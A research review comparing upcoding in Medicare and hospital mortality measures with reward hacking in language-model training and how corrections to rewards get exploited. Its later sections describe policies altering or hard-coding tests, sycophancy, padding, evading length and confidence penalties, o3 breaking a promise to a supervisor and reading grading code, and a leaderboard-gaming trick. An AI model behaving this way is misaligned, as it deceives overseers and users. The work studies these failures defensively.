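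England has clearer evidence on recording. The research company Dr Foster published a mortality ratio for each hospital, and hospitals that recorded little palliative care (care meant to relieve suffering rather than cure) tended to get worse ratios. Recording more of it would raise the expected number of deaths. Qiu and colleagues cite reports of a drastic increase between 2006 and 2013 in the share of deaths that hospitals recorded under palliative care, and they treat it as an abuse of the measure. Some of the increase could reflect better care for dying patients, but a change in recording would have improved the ratio whether or not care improved.

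The later official measure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Index, did not adjust for palliative care. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013), it adjusted for the patient's age, sex, other recorded illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency, within groups of patients admitted for the same condition. It also counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. A hospital could no longer improve its result by recording palliative care, but it could still do so by recording more of its patients' other illnesses.

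Jacques and colleagues calculated the index for every general hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) in England from April 2005 to September 2010. They used the same weights throughout, so that a given patient counted the same in 2005 as in 2010. The share of patients with other recorded illnesses rose from 26 to 35 per cent, while the average age rose by only about a year. Jacques and colleagues think better recording by hospitals is a more likely explanation than patients becoming so much more ill.

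They then repeated the calculation without the other illnesses.

| | Start of period | End of period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index with other illnesses | 112 | 85 | 24% |
| Index without other illnesses | 108 | 89 | 18% |

The change in recorded illness accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement. Better hospital care may not explain all of the rest. Deaths fell from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions, but death rates in the general population were falling too, and hospitals were admitting more people for a day or less who might previously have stayed at home. Jacques and colleagues do, however, cite audits of heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures that found real improvements in survival.

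Recording fewer diagnoses can also make a hospital look worse. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines a trust in Shropshire whose Dr Foster ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year, which marked it as having high mortality. The number of deaths had hardly changed, but the expected number had fallen. The ratio rose most at one of the trust's two hospitals, from 105 to 130. Staff there had been recording fewer diagnoses per admission, which made its patients look less ill. If they had really been less ill, they should have gone home sooner, but they were staying longer. The trust reviewed patients' notes and found no significant concerns about their care.

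Recording does not explain the whole jump. The ratio at the other hospital rose from 95 to 110 even though staff there had begun to record more diagnoses. Mohammed and Stevens say they cannot easily quantify how much of the trust's increase came from recording.

The case suggests that a hospital might record more diagnoses just to avoid looking dangerous. According to Jacques and colleagues, the official index is recalculated every quarter, so it compares hospitals with one another rather than with their own past. If every hospital recorded more illness to the same degree, the recalculation would cancel out the effect and none would gain. A hospital that did not keep up with the others would look worse.

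### How much recording adds to payments now

MedPAC projects that plan members' risk scores will be about 10 per cent higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to cut plans' scores by at least 5.9 per cent, and Medicare has never cut them by more than this minimum. The scores will therefore still be about 4 per cent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which MedPAC expects to cost $22 billion. It attributes another $57 billion to favourable selection. These add up to $79 billion, slightly more than MedPAC's total of $76 billion in extra spending, because it estimates that without these two effects Medicare would spend about $3 billion less on plan members than in the traditional programme.

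To estimate the effect of recording, MedPAC (2023) described a method that needs only four national averages:

recording effect = (plan risk score / traditional risk score) ÷ (plan demographic score / traditional demographic score).

The demographic score leaves out diagnoses and uses only facts such as age and sex. If plan members had risk scores 8 per cent higher than people in traditional Medicare and demographic scores 2 per cent lower, dividing 1.08 by 0.98 would give about 1.10. The method attributes the whole 10 per cent to recording, so it overstates the effect if plan members are sicker than other people of the same age and sex, and understates it if they are healthier. In Brown and colleagues' data, people who joined plans had lower risk scores beforehand than those who stayed in traditional Medicare, which suggests that the method understates the effect. But those data end in 2006,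 when private plans were much smaller.

In January 2026, Albanese and colleagues, officials at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published a much lower figure. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that they recalculated scores from 2022 diagnoses using Medicare's latest formula, which ignores about 2,000 codes that plans could easily add and that had little to do with members' health. With this formula, plans' scores would have been only 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points too high after the 5.9 per cent cut.

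In *MedPAC*, a memo for the insurance industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) contrasted this figure with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10 per cent and argued that MedPAC's methods were at fault. But the two figures apply to different formulas. Plans' scores were about 10 per cent too high in 2022 under the formula then in force, and KFF reports that the CMS analysis also gives 10 per cent for that formula.

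| Estimate | Year | Formula | Excess after the 5.9 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | 2022 | In force at the time | About 10% |
| CMS officials | 2022 | Latest, applied in retrospect | 1.5–2.0% |
| MedPAC | 2026, projected | Latest | About 4% |

The remaining disagreement is between estimates of 1.5 to 2 per cent and 4 per cent. KFF explains it by saying that the gap between plans' recording and traditional Medicare's grows every year, so an estimate for 2026 should be higher than one for 2022. To account for the difference, the gap would have to grow by roughly half a percentage point a year.

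The CMS calculation also assumes that plans would have recorded the same diagnoses under the new formula. Adler and colleagues therefore think the calculation probably overstates how much the new formula helps. Ippolito said in a Health Affairs (2026) podcast that insurers "reoptimize" whenever the rules change. In 2022, plans had no reason to concentrate on the diagnoses that the new formula would pay for, so their records from that year cannot show how they would respond to it.

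MedPAC's 4 per cent is uncertain because it is projected from 2024 scores. According to Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, MedPAC had estimated that plans' scores would be 16.4 per cent too high in 2025, before the 5.9 per cent cut. A year later, with newer data, it lowered this to 12.5 per cent. That revision of 3.9 percentage points is about as large as the excess it now projects for 2026. The Congressional Budget Office also puts the excess at about 4 per cent, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). But the actual scores for 2026 will be a better test of either estimate.

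## Whether language models can manipulate the features used to correct their reward

A health plan reports the diagnoses that raise its payment, but a language model does not report the length of its answers, so it cannot make 300 tokens count as 200. The equivalent of upcoding, if there is one, is meeting the target for the measured feature without fixing the fault that feature stands for. For example, an answer could meet a length target and still be mostly filler.

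Researchers have tested this much less than whether policies move to other features. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting rewards and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere or overcorrected. Showing that a policy had learned to satisfy the correction itself would take still more evidence. The existing evidence is mostly indirect and differs between adjustment variables.

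### Token count

A policy under a length penalty could write in a clipped style that leaves out explanations. It could also move text somewhere the penalty does not count, such as a hidden reasoning section or an attached file. Both would lower the count without giving users the concise answers they wanted. No one seems to have published an experiment that checks for either in a policy trained under a length penalty. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, they recorded how many tokens the policies used but not what the policies left out.

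The token count is exact, but the amount of reward deducted per token is an estimate. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this amount, the slope g, depends on the test data as well as the reward model. If the policy starts giving different answers, the slope can change, and the developer then multiplies a correct count by an outdated estimate.

### Leaderboards that correct for length

The best-described way to exploit a length correction comes from the evaluation of finished models. On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The tested model's score is its win rate, the average probability the judge gives to its answer being the better one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that simply telling a model to give more detail could raise its win rate considerably. To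 correct for this, they fitted the formula

P(tested answer wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + request term).

The model term measures how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline, and the request term allows for some requests being harder than others. The length difference is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. After estimating the terms, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

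The table shows win rates, in per cent, for models told to be either as concise as possible or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Uncorrected, concise | Uncorrected, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

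The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from the request for detail, compared with 15 before. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained slightly more points than before, though less in proportion to its score. Some of these gains may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and one based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

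Dubois and colleagues realised that a developer could exploit the correction by cutting short the answers that a model was likely to get wrong. This is possible because φ is estimated separately for each tested model, from that model's own answers.

Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 60 per cent of comparisons on half the requests and 10 per cent on the other, weaker half. Its overall win rate is 35 per cent, with or without the length correction. The developer then truncates every answer in the weaker half, which lowers the win rate there to 2 per cent and the uncorrected overall win rate to 31 per cent. Because all the short answers are now in the weaker half, the regression attributes the losses there to length. If the request term has no effect, the corrected win rate rises to 60 per cent.

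To prevent this, the researchers added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's quality. They found that the penalty did not affect the scores of models whose developers were not trying to cheat.

This resembles upcoding with true diagnoses, because the short answers really are short but the score is still wrong. However, this is a trick a developer could use, and Dubois and colleagues do not report a policy that learned it in training. A policy trained with a fixed penalty per token could not use it, because shortening a bad answer would raise the reward only by the fixed penalty on the tokens removed. The policy could use it if the developer kept re-estimating the penalty from the policy's own answers.

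### Formatting and tone

Chatbot Arena, the source of the human votes, shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the research group that then ran the site, describes a correction for four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It adds them to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

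Here β is a model's strength, each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. Before rescaling, z is the difference between the two answers' feature values divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The corrected leaderboard ranks models by β alone, which moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

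Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, each γ is the same for all models, so a developer who truncated one model's weak answers would have little influence on γ.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when LMSYS corrected only for formatting, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them. A policy penalised only for lists could write the same long answer in paragraphs and keep most of the advantage. It could also type its headings in capitals, which a count of formatting marks would miss. The leaderboard data cannot show whether any model has learned to do this.

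In April 2025 the company that took over the leaderboard, then called LMArena and now Arena, extended the correction to cover the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. With the new features included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

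The order of events fits the idea that developers moved to features the first correction left out. But voters liked a warm tone, so developers had a reason to train for it whether or not the leaderboard corrected for length. Arena also cautions that cheerful answers may be better in ways its data do not capture.

Tone is easier to manipulate than length because software cannot count it. Arena had a language model sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. A policy could learn to flatter users in wording that such a classifier labels neutral. Corrections that measure hedging or sycophancy from a reward model's activations could have the same weakness, because they also rely on a learned measurement that may fail on unfamiliar text.

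Other features are outside a model's control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two corrections added in May 2026, after the company began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. A model cannot control which side of the screen its answer appears on, so it cannot manipulate the correction for position.

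Even when a feature is measured accurately, correcting for it can go wrong in a setting where it has a different effect. In August 2025, Arena stopped correcting for style on its leaderboard for search tools because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. Developers and researchers have also found ways to game scores on similar leaderboards.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the exception to the rule that policies do not report their adjustment variables. To discourage overconfidence, a developer can ask the policy for the probability c that its answer is right, then subtract (y − c)² from the reward, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy is right with probability p, the average charge is

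p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Misreporting confidence only increases the first term, so the best report is the true probability. This gives the developer an advantage over Medicare, which pays for diagnoses without checking each one. But the second term is zero when p is zero, so a policy could avoid the penalty entirely by giving answers it is sure are wrong and stating zero confidence.

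A reward of one point for each right answer normally removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If p is the policy's accuracy, its average total is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with accuracy. The incentive returns if the developer weights the penalty, p(1 − p), too heavily. With a weight of three, a policy that is right 60 per cent of the time earns an average of 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12. It would do better by deliberately answering every question wrong, which earns zero.

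A policy could also state an accurate confidence level after a paragraph that sounds certain, which would still mislead a reader who went by the tone. For questions without a known answer, a reward model would have to judge whether the policy was right. The policy's stated confidence would then only need to match that judgement, whether or not it was correct.

These possibilities follow from the formula and are not findings about trained policies.

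### Disagreement among reward models

Another correction combines the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. If the models make different mistakes, a bad answer that one model scores too highly should get lower scores from the rest. The developer can simply average the scores. To penalise disagreement, the developer can also subtract the standard deviation from the average, which makes disagreement the adjustment variable.

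Suppose five reward models score a bad answer 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected score of 0.4. A good answer that all five score at 2 ranks higher. But if all five models score the bad answer at 4, the standard deviation is zero and the bad answer ranks higher. The correction therefore doesn't penalize a policy for exploiting an error that the whole ensemble shares.

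Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the standard early test of this approach in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which affects a model's starting weights and its sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then turned every language model into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models of each size per task.

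The 25 models were almost equally accurate on fixed test data. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks that used human preferences. Accuracy on the shared test data did not reveal these large differences in what the models rewarded.

The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models on summaries of Reddit posts. Each ensemble chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with the starting policy's output. With the largest reward models in the ensembles, the chosen summary won 90 per cent of the time if the members came from five different language models and 87.3 per cent if they all came from one, compared with 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average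 usually did no better than using the average alone, though it helped slightly with smaller reward models on this task.

Ensembles also reduced reward hacking when the researchers trained policies on them, but several faults remained:

- In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of answers contained lists. After training, about half the policy's answers did. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone.
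- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of text shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the difference between borderline and unfamiliar answers. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline answers, which reveals their uncertainty. But training can push a policy's answers so far from the original data that all the members make the same mistake with little disagreement.

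This is the best evidence that a policy can satisfy an adjustment variable and still keep the fault, but it is incomplete. The individual reward models produced much the same faults, so the ensemble mostly failed to remove existing exploits and did not create new ones. The researchers tracked these faults in policies trained on the ensemble's average score, which does not penalise disagreement, so the results cannot show whether such a penalty would push a policy toward errors the models share. Testing this would mean training one policy with the penalty and one without it, then comparing how often each made errors that the whole ensemble missed.

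Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several output layers share one network, and others that average the weights of several reward models into one. One comparison it cites found that giving each member its own small set of additional weights worked better against reward hacking than giving it only its own output layer. Another study emphasised the need for diverse rewards. These designs don't address the central weakness, because members that share a network are likely to share its mistakes. Members trained separately on the same preferences can also share mistakes, like the annotators in Ng and colleagues' second theorem.

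### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

A policy can exploit a correction without understanding it. But a policy that has learned to work out what its grader rewards might respond to a correction more quickly, and might follow the correction's wording when users want something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader favoured one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents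 reversed these preferences.

If a model writes code to suit only users, the code should follow the users' supposed preference in both copies, whereas code written to suit the grader should follow the grader's. Describing both preferences together was important because, in earlier trials, models told about only one party tended to assume that the others agreed with it.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Results changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

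The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. To finish a task, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test involving falsified reports gave a similar result.

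These results suggest that a policy late in training might treat a correction as information about what now earns a high score. If it learned that the grader subtracted points for length, it might shorten answers even for users who had asked for detail. In tests designed to reveal whether models look for such rules, some versions of o3 searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of runs.

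The same sensitivity could make a good correction more effective. The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the rate fell to 9 per cent. A policy like this would be dangerous mainly where the corrected reward still differed from what the developer wanted.

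Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. On short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to exploit one reward may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

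None of these experiments trained a policy on a corrected reward. The researchers changed what the models believed about the grader, and the further training may have changed the models in other ways. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises with an automated code grader, not conversations scored by a reward model, and the evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run. A direct test would train an early and a late version of the same model under the same length penalty and compare how often each avoided the penalty by leaving out something the user needed.

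## Whether repeated correction wears the problem down

Medicare has corrected its payments to private plans repeatedly since 2000, and developers often train and repair a language model over several rounds. The losses from exploitation could shrink with each round, or they could return in another form at about the same size. Distinguishing these outcomes requires measuring the total loss, such as excess payment or lost true reward, over several corrections, because the fault that a correction targeted may shrink in either case.

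### Medicare's corrections since 2004

The 2004 formula predicted costs much better than the demographic one, but it gave plans a reason to record more diagnoses, so Medicare had to correct for the extra recording too. Since 2010, Medicare has cut plans' risk scores by a flat percentage, which reached the current legal minimum of 5.9 per cent in 2018.

A flat cut lowers payments but leaves most of the incentive in place. In the earlier example of the 73-year-old man, finding morbid obesity in a chart review raised the plan's payment by $1,968, compared with $2,092 without the cut. The cut also applies to plans that record no more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does, so they lose money unless they start recording more.

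Correa and Patil trace MedPAC's estimates of the excess that remained after the cut. Extra recording raised payments by 4 per cent in 2018 and 2019 and by about 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and is projected to raise them by 4 per cent again in 2026. The excess cost $7 billion to $10 billion a year in 2018 and 2019, but is projected to cost $22 billion in 2026 because Medicare now pays private plans much more.

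### What the latest formula removed

The fall since 2023 came partly from the latest payment formula, V28, which Medicare phased in from 2024 to 2026. V28 leaves out many codes that plans could easily add. It also sets the same payment for some related diagnoses, so plans earn nothing extra by recording the more serious one.

In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, MedPAC analyst Johnson (2026) calculated plans' 2024 risk scores under both the old formula and V28. The scores exceeded those of similar people in traditional Medicare by 18 per cent under the old formula, but by only 9 per cent under V28. This fits MedPAC's estimate that V28 reduces the difference by 2.9 percentage points in each of its three phase-in years.

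Unlike the flat cut, V28 generally took the most from the insurers that recorded diagnoses most heavily. Insurers whose scores had been 10 to 15 per cent too high under the old formula lost an average of 5.5 points, and those whose scores had been 20 to 25 per cent too high lost 11.5 points. A few insurers above 25 per cent lost 23.3 points.

Insurers still have much of the opportunity to raise revenue through coding. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that contributed most to the difference between how often plans and traditional Medicare recorded diagnoses. The codes that V28 dropped accounted for 30 per cent of the difference for these conditions. The other 70 per cent came from codes that still earn money, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Of these codes, 29 accounted for 52 per cent of the difference, so an insurer looking for new revenue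 could concentrate on them.

Like the CMS officials' calculation, Johnson's comparison uses diagnoses from before V28 affected any payments, so it shows only what V28 saves if plans do not change how they record diagnoses. Johnson warns that plans may adapt, and Correa and Patil report that companies already sell training courses, coding manuals and AI tools for V28. No one seems to have published a study of how plans have changed their recording in response. The inspector general of the US health department has announced a review of the two formulas, *Trends, Patterns, and Key Comparisons Related to CMS-HCC Risk Adjustment*.

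Past growth gives a rough idea of how long the saving might last. The excess from recording grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year between 2018–2019 and 2022–2023. At that pace, plans would need almost six years to regain the 8.7 points that V28 removed. It could take longer, because newer data show slower growth.

### Total payments and the next correction

MedPAC's estimate of total excess payment fell from 20 per cent for 2025 to 14 per cent for 2026, but much of that drop reflects a revision of the 2025 figure rather than a real decline. MedPAC lowered its estimate of the recording difference for 2025 by 3.9 points, more than the 2.9 points it attributes to a year of V28. It also included patients with kidney failure for the first time.

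Plans seem to have coped well with V28. A plan that bids below its benchmark receives a rebate as part of its Medicare payment, and it spends most of that rebate on extra benefits for members. Rebates reached a record average of $2,660 per member in 2026, more than double their 2018 level. MedPAC believes plans kept rebates high by adjusting their bids. The high rebates suggest that Medicare could have corrected payments further without forcing plans to cut benefits. They are not evidence that plans found new diagnoses to record, because rebates also depend on benchmarks and quality bonuses.

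The next correction starts in 2027, when Medicare will begin ignoring diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which are records that the insurer has not connected to a particular visit or service. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), this will lower plans' risk scores by an average of 1.53 per cent. The figure would have been 1.78 per cent without an exception for people who switch insurers. Insurers can still earn money from a diagnosis found in a chart review if they link the review to a visit, so they could respond by linking more reviews.

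The exclusion is also too small to offset the underlying trend in recording, which CMS expects to raise plans' scores by 2.5 per cent in the same year. CMS had proposed re-estimating the formula from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 costs, but decided to give plans more time to adjust to V28. It will therefore set 2027 payments using the relationship between 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs.

### Germany's exclusion rule

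Germany's public health insurers, called sickness funds, receive risk-adjusted payments based partly on groups of diagnoses. If the number of people recorded in a group rises conspicuously, a standing rule can exclude the group from the payment formula, so that no fund receives extra money for it. An expert report from the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung, the federal office that administers the payments, reviews the rule's two thresholds. One determines when an increase is conspicuous, and the other protects groups with few patients, where a handful of new cases could look like a surge.

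The rule's nickname is *Manipulationsbremse*, or manipulation brake. According to a Bundestag document, the government's scientific advisers on risk adjustment had to study its effects in 2023. A 2025 evaluation for the federal health ministry covers it along with checks on the data and the design of the diagnosis groups.

Officials do not have to prove why recording rose, which is an advantage of the rule but also its main risk. If a disease really becomes more common, excluding it takes money from the funds whose members have it and makes those members less profitable to insure. This overcorrection could bring back the selection that risk adjustment was meant to prevent. Funds could also stay under the threshold by recording slightly more in many groups instead of much more in one. Each fund has little reason to hold back, because it keeps the whole gain from its own recording while all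 the funds share the consequences of an exclusion.

### New labels for the current policy's answers

A developer can also respond to the optimiser's current behaviour by collecting new preferences on the trained policy's answers. The developer then trains a new reward model on those preferences, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. Researchers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each new reward model learns from answers closer to the ones it will score.

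Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger "gold" reward model replaced human annotators and supplied the true reward.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed and became negative once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the true reward narrowed over the rounds, but the gains levelled off after three, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

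The best results came from keeping the labels from every round, partly because more data makes a reward model harder to exploit, whichever policy wrote the answers. But when Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the fourth round was still much better than the first. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement must have come from labelling more recent answers.

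The policy also had to start over each round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A corrected reward may fail to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Restarting avoids this problem but discards any useful progress.

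This is good evidence that repeated correction can reduce the total loss. Wolf and colleagues did not classify the exploits, so the remaining loss could come from old faults or new ones. The gold model could also share some faults with the reward models it was used to train. If it also gave higher scores to long answers, padding would have looked like an improvement.

### Training against known exploits

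A developer can also search for faults before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model to attack a reward model. If an answer scored above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker earned

target's score − λ × second reward model's score.

When λ is 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second reward model earns 21 points. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target overrates but the second model does not.

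Human judges found that the attack succeeded in 79 to 100 per cent of cases against three leading reward models. Each had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data, each paired with a good ordinary answer labelled as better. They trained a new reward model on this data and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. In a simulated setting, however, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the correction mainly delayed or reduced the decline that followed.

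The method needed no new human labels, but it tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the trained policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The attack failed after two rounds, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the attack searches only for answers on which two reward models disagree. It therefore misses any fault they share, as an ensemble does.

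*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares this method with two others that use exploits found by a different attacker. The simpler one retrains the reward model once on those exploits. The other trains a classifier, called the auditor, to estimate from the reward model's activations how likely an answer is to be genuine. During the policy's training, it multiplies each reward by a power of this probability, so answers with a low probability get little reward.

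The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the answers or altering the tests. The last two rows come from the sycophancy task, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the policy to its starting point.

| | Before training | Uncorrected reward | Bukharin and colleagues' method | Retrained once | Auditor |
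|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Win rate (%) | – | 62.3 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 71.8 |

Retraining once removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, but less than half of the increase in code gaming. It also lowered helpfulness by almost nine points, while the auditor lowered it by less than one. The paper attributes this to the policy's ability to eventually find a way around a reward model that developers repair only once. The figures do not establish this explanation, because the remaining exploits could be the original ones at a lower rate, and the auditor did not change during the policy's training either.

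The same paper provides evidence against a simple shift from one exploit to another. An auditor trained only on sycophancy also reduced average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72 to 42 per cent. If the policy had simply switched exploits, both figures should have risen. The sycophancy auditor had a weaker effect on code gaming, which fell from 61 to 48 per cent. The policy may still have turned to an exploit that nobody measured, but the higher win rates suggest that the answers improved overall.

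### Correcting several features at once

Developers can avoid some rounds of repair by correcting several known faults together. An auditor trained on sycophancy, length and code gaming was almost as effective against each as an auditor trained on that exploit alone. With the combined auditor, sycophancy was 39.2 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent with the specialised one. Average length was 165 tokens compared with 162, and code gaming was 21.4 per cent compared with 19.6.

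Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with BIASREDUCER, their method for editing a reward model's output layer. One version chose a single attribute to correct for each data set, and the other combined several. The table shows the average gain in accuracy across five reward models, in percentage points.

| Test | One correction | Several corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs in RM-Bench | 6.2 | 8.3 |
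| Human comparisons where style conflicts with preference | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The single correction achieved about three quarters of the combined gain on the first test and almost nine tenths on the others. This is unsurprising, because the method chooses the attribute that seems to matter most. Further corrections helped, but less.

These gains were measured on fixed test data, and the method chooses from a list of attributes the developer wrote in advance. A longer list leaves fewer known faults, but it cannot correct a fault nobody has thought of.

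### Better graders and rewritten rules

For open-ended questions, many developers now score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the weight of all of them. The criteria are in plain language, so a developer who notices an exploit can rewrite a criterion or switch to a better grader.

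In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a better grader. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as grader. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which a policy had newly earned credit. They counted a credit as wrong if three leading models all judged that the answer did not meet the criterion.

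With the weaker grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The weaker grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits in total.

The kinds of error hardly changed. About a third of the wrong credits were for criteria with several parts, where the answer met only some of them. This share was similar for both graders and throughout training. Better grading therefore made exploitation rarer without moving it to a new kind of error. However, GPT-OSS-120B was also much more expensive to run.

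However, a better grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a rubric-based grader preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts in this study, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include, so a policy could gain points by making more claims. It could also meet some safety criteria by adding a standard warning to consult a doctor.

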